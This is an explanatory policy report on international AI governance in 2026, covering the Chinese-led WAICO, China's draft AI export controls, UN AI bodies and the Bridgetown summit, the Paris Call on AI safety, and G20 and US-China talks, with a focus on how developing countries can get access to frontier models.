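On 17 June, as the Evian summit ended, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join an AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up. Five days earlier, the US government had barred every foreign national from using two American models, and G7 delegates were discussing an exception for a few partners. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) saw two systems forming, with China offering cheap or free models while the G7 debated who could use American ones.

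Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. The signatories included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and describes WAICO as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. But the members promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

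The members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither publication mentions a promise in the agreement to supply models or computing power. In his speech the next day, Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about seven a year for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. A few trained engineers could help a small ministry a lot, but they would still need a model and the computing power to run it.

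WAICO has no frontier model to share. Chinese models belong to companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Countries can download the weights these companies publish without joining WAICO, and there is no sign that members will get the next model earlier. Membership may bring other benefits, such as influence over technical standards and goodwill in Beijing.

The US State Department's August draft letter warned countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives. If that becomes policy, a country such as Indonesia will have to weigh China's goodwill against American investment.

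Stan's two systems describe the diplomacy better than they describe how people use models. A ministry in either camp can run Kimi on its own servers and also pay for Claude or ChatGPT, unless the US or Chinese government prevents it.

### What China's draft export controls exempt

On 16 October, three months after founding WAICO, China proposed limits on its own exports. The commerce and science ministries' draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

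Companies may not export technology on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export technology on its restricted list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the AI technologies that the ministries want to prohibit. These include the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information infrastructure. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted in the article, summed up the draft as a ban on exporting "core" large models and a restriction on exporting "important" ones. How officials distinguish between the two could determine whether a future model can be exported from China at all.

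The ministries also listed what the controls would not cover:

- **Technology that is already public.** If a company has released it as open source, or researchers have published it in academic papers, it falls outside the controls.
- **Remote access.** Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps, online software services and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report.

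If a health ministry in Kenya used DeepSeek through its website and downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, both uses would be exempt from licensing. A Chinese company would need a licence to install an unpublished model on the ministry's own servers if the model contained restricted technology.

China's draft and the US order of 12 June therefore treat ordinary foreign users in opposite ways.

| Use by someone abroad | US order of 12 June | Chinese draft of 16 October |
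|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Needed a licence | Exempt |
| On weights that are already public | Did not arise, because both models were closed | Exempt |
| On weights that a company wants to publish in future | Did not arise | Simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| On an unpublished model installed abroad | Needed a licence | Licence or ban if the model contains listed technology |

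The comparison makes China look a little better than it should. The US order covered two of the strongest models in the world and lasted 18 days, while the Chinese draft is a general rule that would stay in force. Because it is still a draft, officials could also change the exemptions.

The third row of the table matters most to a country that relies on open weights. The exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain. The commerce ministry separately promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company may need some form of approval before it publishes a new model containing listed technology. If so, the Kenyan ministry could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Beijing could stop it from getting the next version. Officials may intend to approve nearly every release, but they would still have a legal way to refuse one.

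The exemption for remote access may not last either. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including models the companies had not yet released.

The ministry's reasons sound much like Washington's. It cited the danger that people would use AI to write malicious code and attack critical systems, and said the revision did not target any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The Reuters report adds that Beijing had worried about the abilities of models like Mythos. Chinese developers may soon have models that Beijing considers as dangerous as Washington considered Fable 5, and the draft gives Beijing a published procedure for handling them. Developers and foreign customers could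 read the draft's categories and comment on them until 15 November, which nobody could do with Lutnick's letter.

Some foreign analysts took the draft as a sign that China was cutting off foreign access to its AI. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, disputed this, saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already completed the registration that exporters need while the rules are pending (上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026)). Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, also said that export controls usually stop short of a ban, but noted that registration applied at once, even to exports already under way (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)). The registrations so far suggest that Beijing wants to know what its companies are sending abroad but is not yet trying to stop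 them.

### The United Nations

The UN is the only one of these forums that nearly every country belongs to. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the rules, first met in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against appointing them. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July.

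Guterres explained the purpose of the two bodies to the Security Council on 24 November. The dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all "the same evidence to work from", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The two bodies thus offer access to discussion and information, which could help a government that cannot afford its own testing institute, but the panel has no models to share.

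Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued in September that we already had the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks. Governments had been slow to follow one. At the General Assembly that month, 135 leaders mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported at the time that France had not signed the call.

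On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

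Such a framework could widen or narrow access. If the United States and Kenya accepted the same tests, American officials would have less reason to deny Kenyan users a model that passed. But if governments agreed that some capabilities were too dangerous for general release, developers would have to hold back more models, and countries outside the first group of approved users would wait longer.

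The one-year target looks ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. The General Assembly can only recommend a framework. The Security Council can impose obligations, but either the United States or China can veto them. Any UN framework that binds the main developers will therefore need the agreement of both governments, which already control those developers.

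### What did developing countries ask for?

In Bridgetown the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, called for all countries to be able to build AI, test it and use it as they choose. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also lists what the summit's participants wanted:

- a basic level of computing power for every country, through shared regional pools of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models
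- stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South
- support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control

They also called on governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. The report does not mention early access to restricted cyber models, which the G7 delegates had wanted at Evian. Some developing countries hoped for more from Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said there in July that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

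Mottley's three verbs describe activities with different requirements. To build a model, a country needs chips, electricity and engineers. To test one, it needs the developer's permission or published weights. It can use most models with an internet connection and some money. But it can use them as it chooses only if nobody else can switch them off, which suggests running open-weight models on servers that it or its neighbours control.

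Regional pools could therefore be more useful than they sound. Suppose Caribbean governments bought ten servers with eight B200 chips each, at $400,000 a server. The pool would cost $4 million, plus electricity and staff. If each server produced 5,000 tokens a second and each official needed 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the pool could serve about 14,000 officials with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The speed and daily use are assumptions, and the pool would serve fewer people if they all used it at the same time. But a development bank could afford such a pool, though it could not afford to train a frontier model.

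As with the shared models that US allies are considering, Washington could refuse to sell more chips and the host country could cut off its partners. The members could reduce the second risk by splitting the servers between two countries.

A regional pool, like any use of open weights, would give nobody a head start against attackers. A small country with few security engineers may need early warning more than a large one does. Its best chance is probably to receive patches and alerts from organisations that have the stronger models, and it can use these without having access to the models.

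### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company chiefs and researchers on 9 November, some by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call that day, along with ten companies. According to the Canadian government's page, the text remained open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, no longer including the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

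Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The signatories hope to make advanced AI widely available, but their commitments are about safety. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, with shared tools and methods. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also want the international network of testing bodies to make evaluation methods and results more "accessible to countries across different regions". Those countries would get the test results but would have to arrange their own access to the models.

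This promise will still help if the signatories keep it. Sierra Leone has no institute like AISI, but with comparable results from several testers, its government could choose a model for its hospitals without relying on the seller's figures. But the results that matter most in the cyber dispute, such as working attack methods, are the ones testers will most often treat as sensitive.

The commitment on outside testing is weak. Developers will support independent evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer can therefore decline a test it considers inappropriate without breaking the commitment. Existing practices also allowed Anthropic to launch Mythos 5.1 two months earlier without giving it to AISI. The signatories set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained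 that the call is too weak.

Two other passages matter to foreign users. Developers promise to have a way of shutting down their models, which is sensible if a model behaves dangerously, but they do not promise to warn customers first or to keep an older version running. Governments and companies also commit to sharing information about serious incidents. Allied governments might have learned from a rapid alert in June that officials in Washington thought Fable 5's safeguards had failed. However, the signatories did not require alerts to cover decisions to cut off access, and the US government is not a signatory.

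The call also lists a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" as a point of agreement. Anthropic and its foreign customers had no such framework on 12 June. European or Canadian diplomats can quote the phrase to Washington, but it will carry limited weight there because the US declined to sign the call.

### The G20 and the US-China talks

The G20 brings together the United States and China, where the main AI developers are based, and several large countries that depend on those developers, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Because China is a member, the G20 is better placed than the G7 to discuss Chinese open-weight models. Like the G7, it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders agree.

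The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has a large say over the agenda. Britain takes over in 2027 and wants to use the forum to promote international AI standards, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain could also bring the G20, which includes China, Carney's idea of an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. But China is unlikely to accept standards written by American companies and their allies, so a G20 version would probably be vaguer than the one Carney discussed at Evian.

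The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. They have agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China Money Network, summarising a report in The National, links the start of AI discussions to Xi's visit to the United States. Neither that summary nor the Reuters report mentions foreign access to models.

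The talks could still affect access in every other country, because the companies that make nearly all the strongest models come under these two governments. If the two governments agreed to ban open release of models above a certain cyber capability, they would slow the spread of dangerous tools, but they would also remove the substitute that other countries turn to when they cannot get American models. Nobody has reported such a proposal, and Beijing has little reason to give up the popularity that open models bring it abroad. If the two governments did discuss one, other countries would not take part.

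### Could a forum supply a frontier model?

A bank in Nairobi can use Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic approves the bank and the US government does not intervene. A UN General Assembly vote or WAICO membership would not change either condition. Governments could change the second by persuading the United States to make a binding promise of continued access or notice, but no forum has drafted one.

An international organisation can, however, obtain access as a customer. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency both got access from American companies in 2026, and a UN agency could also apply. It could use the model to look for flaws in software that many poorer countries share, such as DHIS2, an open-source system that dozens of health ministries use to track diseases and vaccinations. The maintainers would fix the flaws, and every ministry that installed the update would benefit without needing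 access to the model. Those fixes would remain in place even if Washington later ended the agency's access, which it could still do.

Giving the agency access would cost less than giving each ministry its own, and would add only one user who might leak the model. It would work less well for software that only one country uses. The agency would also have to convince American officials that staff from UN members such as China and Russia could not reach the model. A regional body with fewer members, such as the African Union, might find that easier.

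Companies could also do more through the forums they have joined. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris Call, whose signatories could promise to give foreign public services as much notice of a shutdown as the law allows. In June, this promise might have given those services only a few hours' notice, because Lutnick's letter took effect at once. It would help more when a company withdraws a model for its own reasons.
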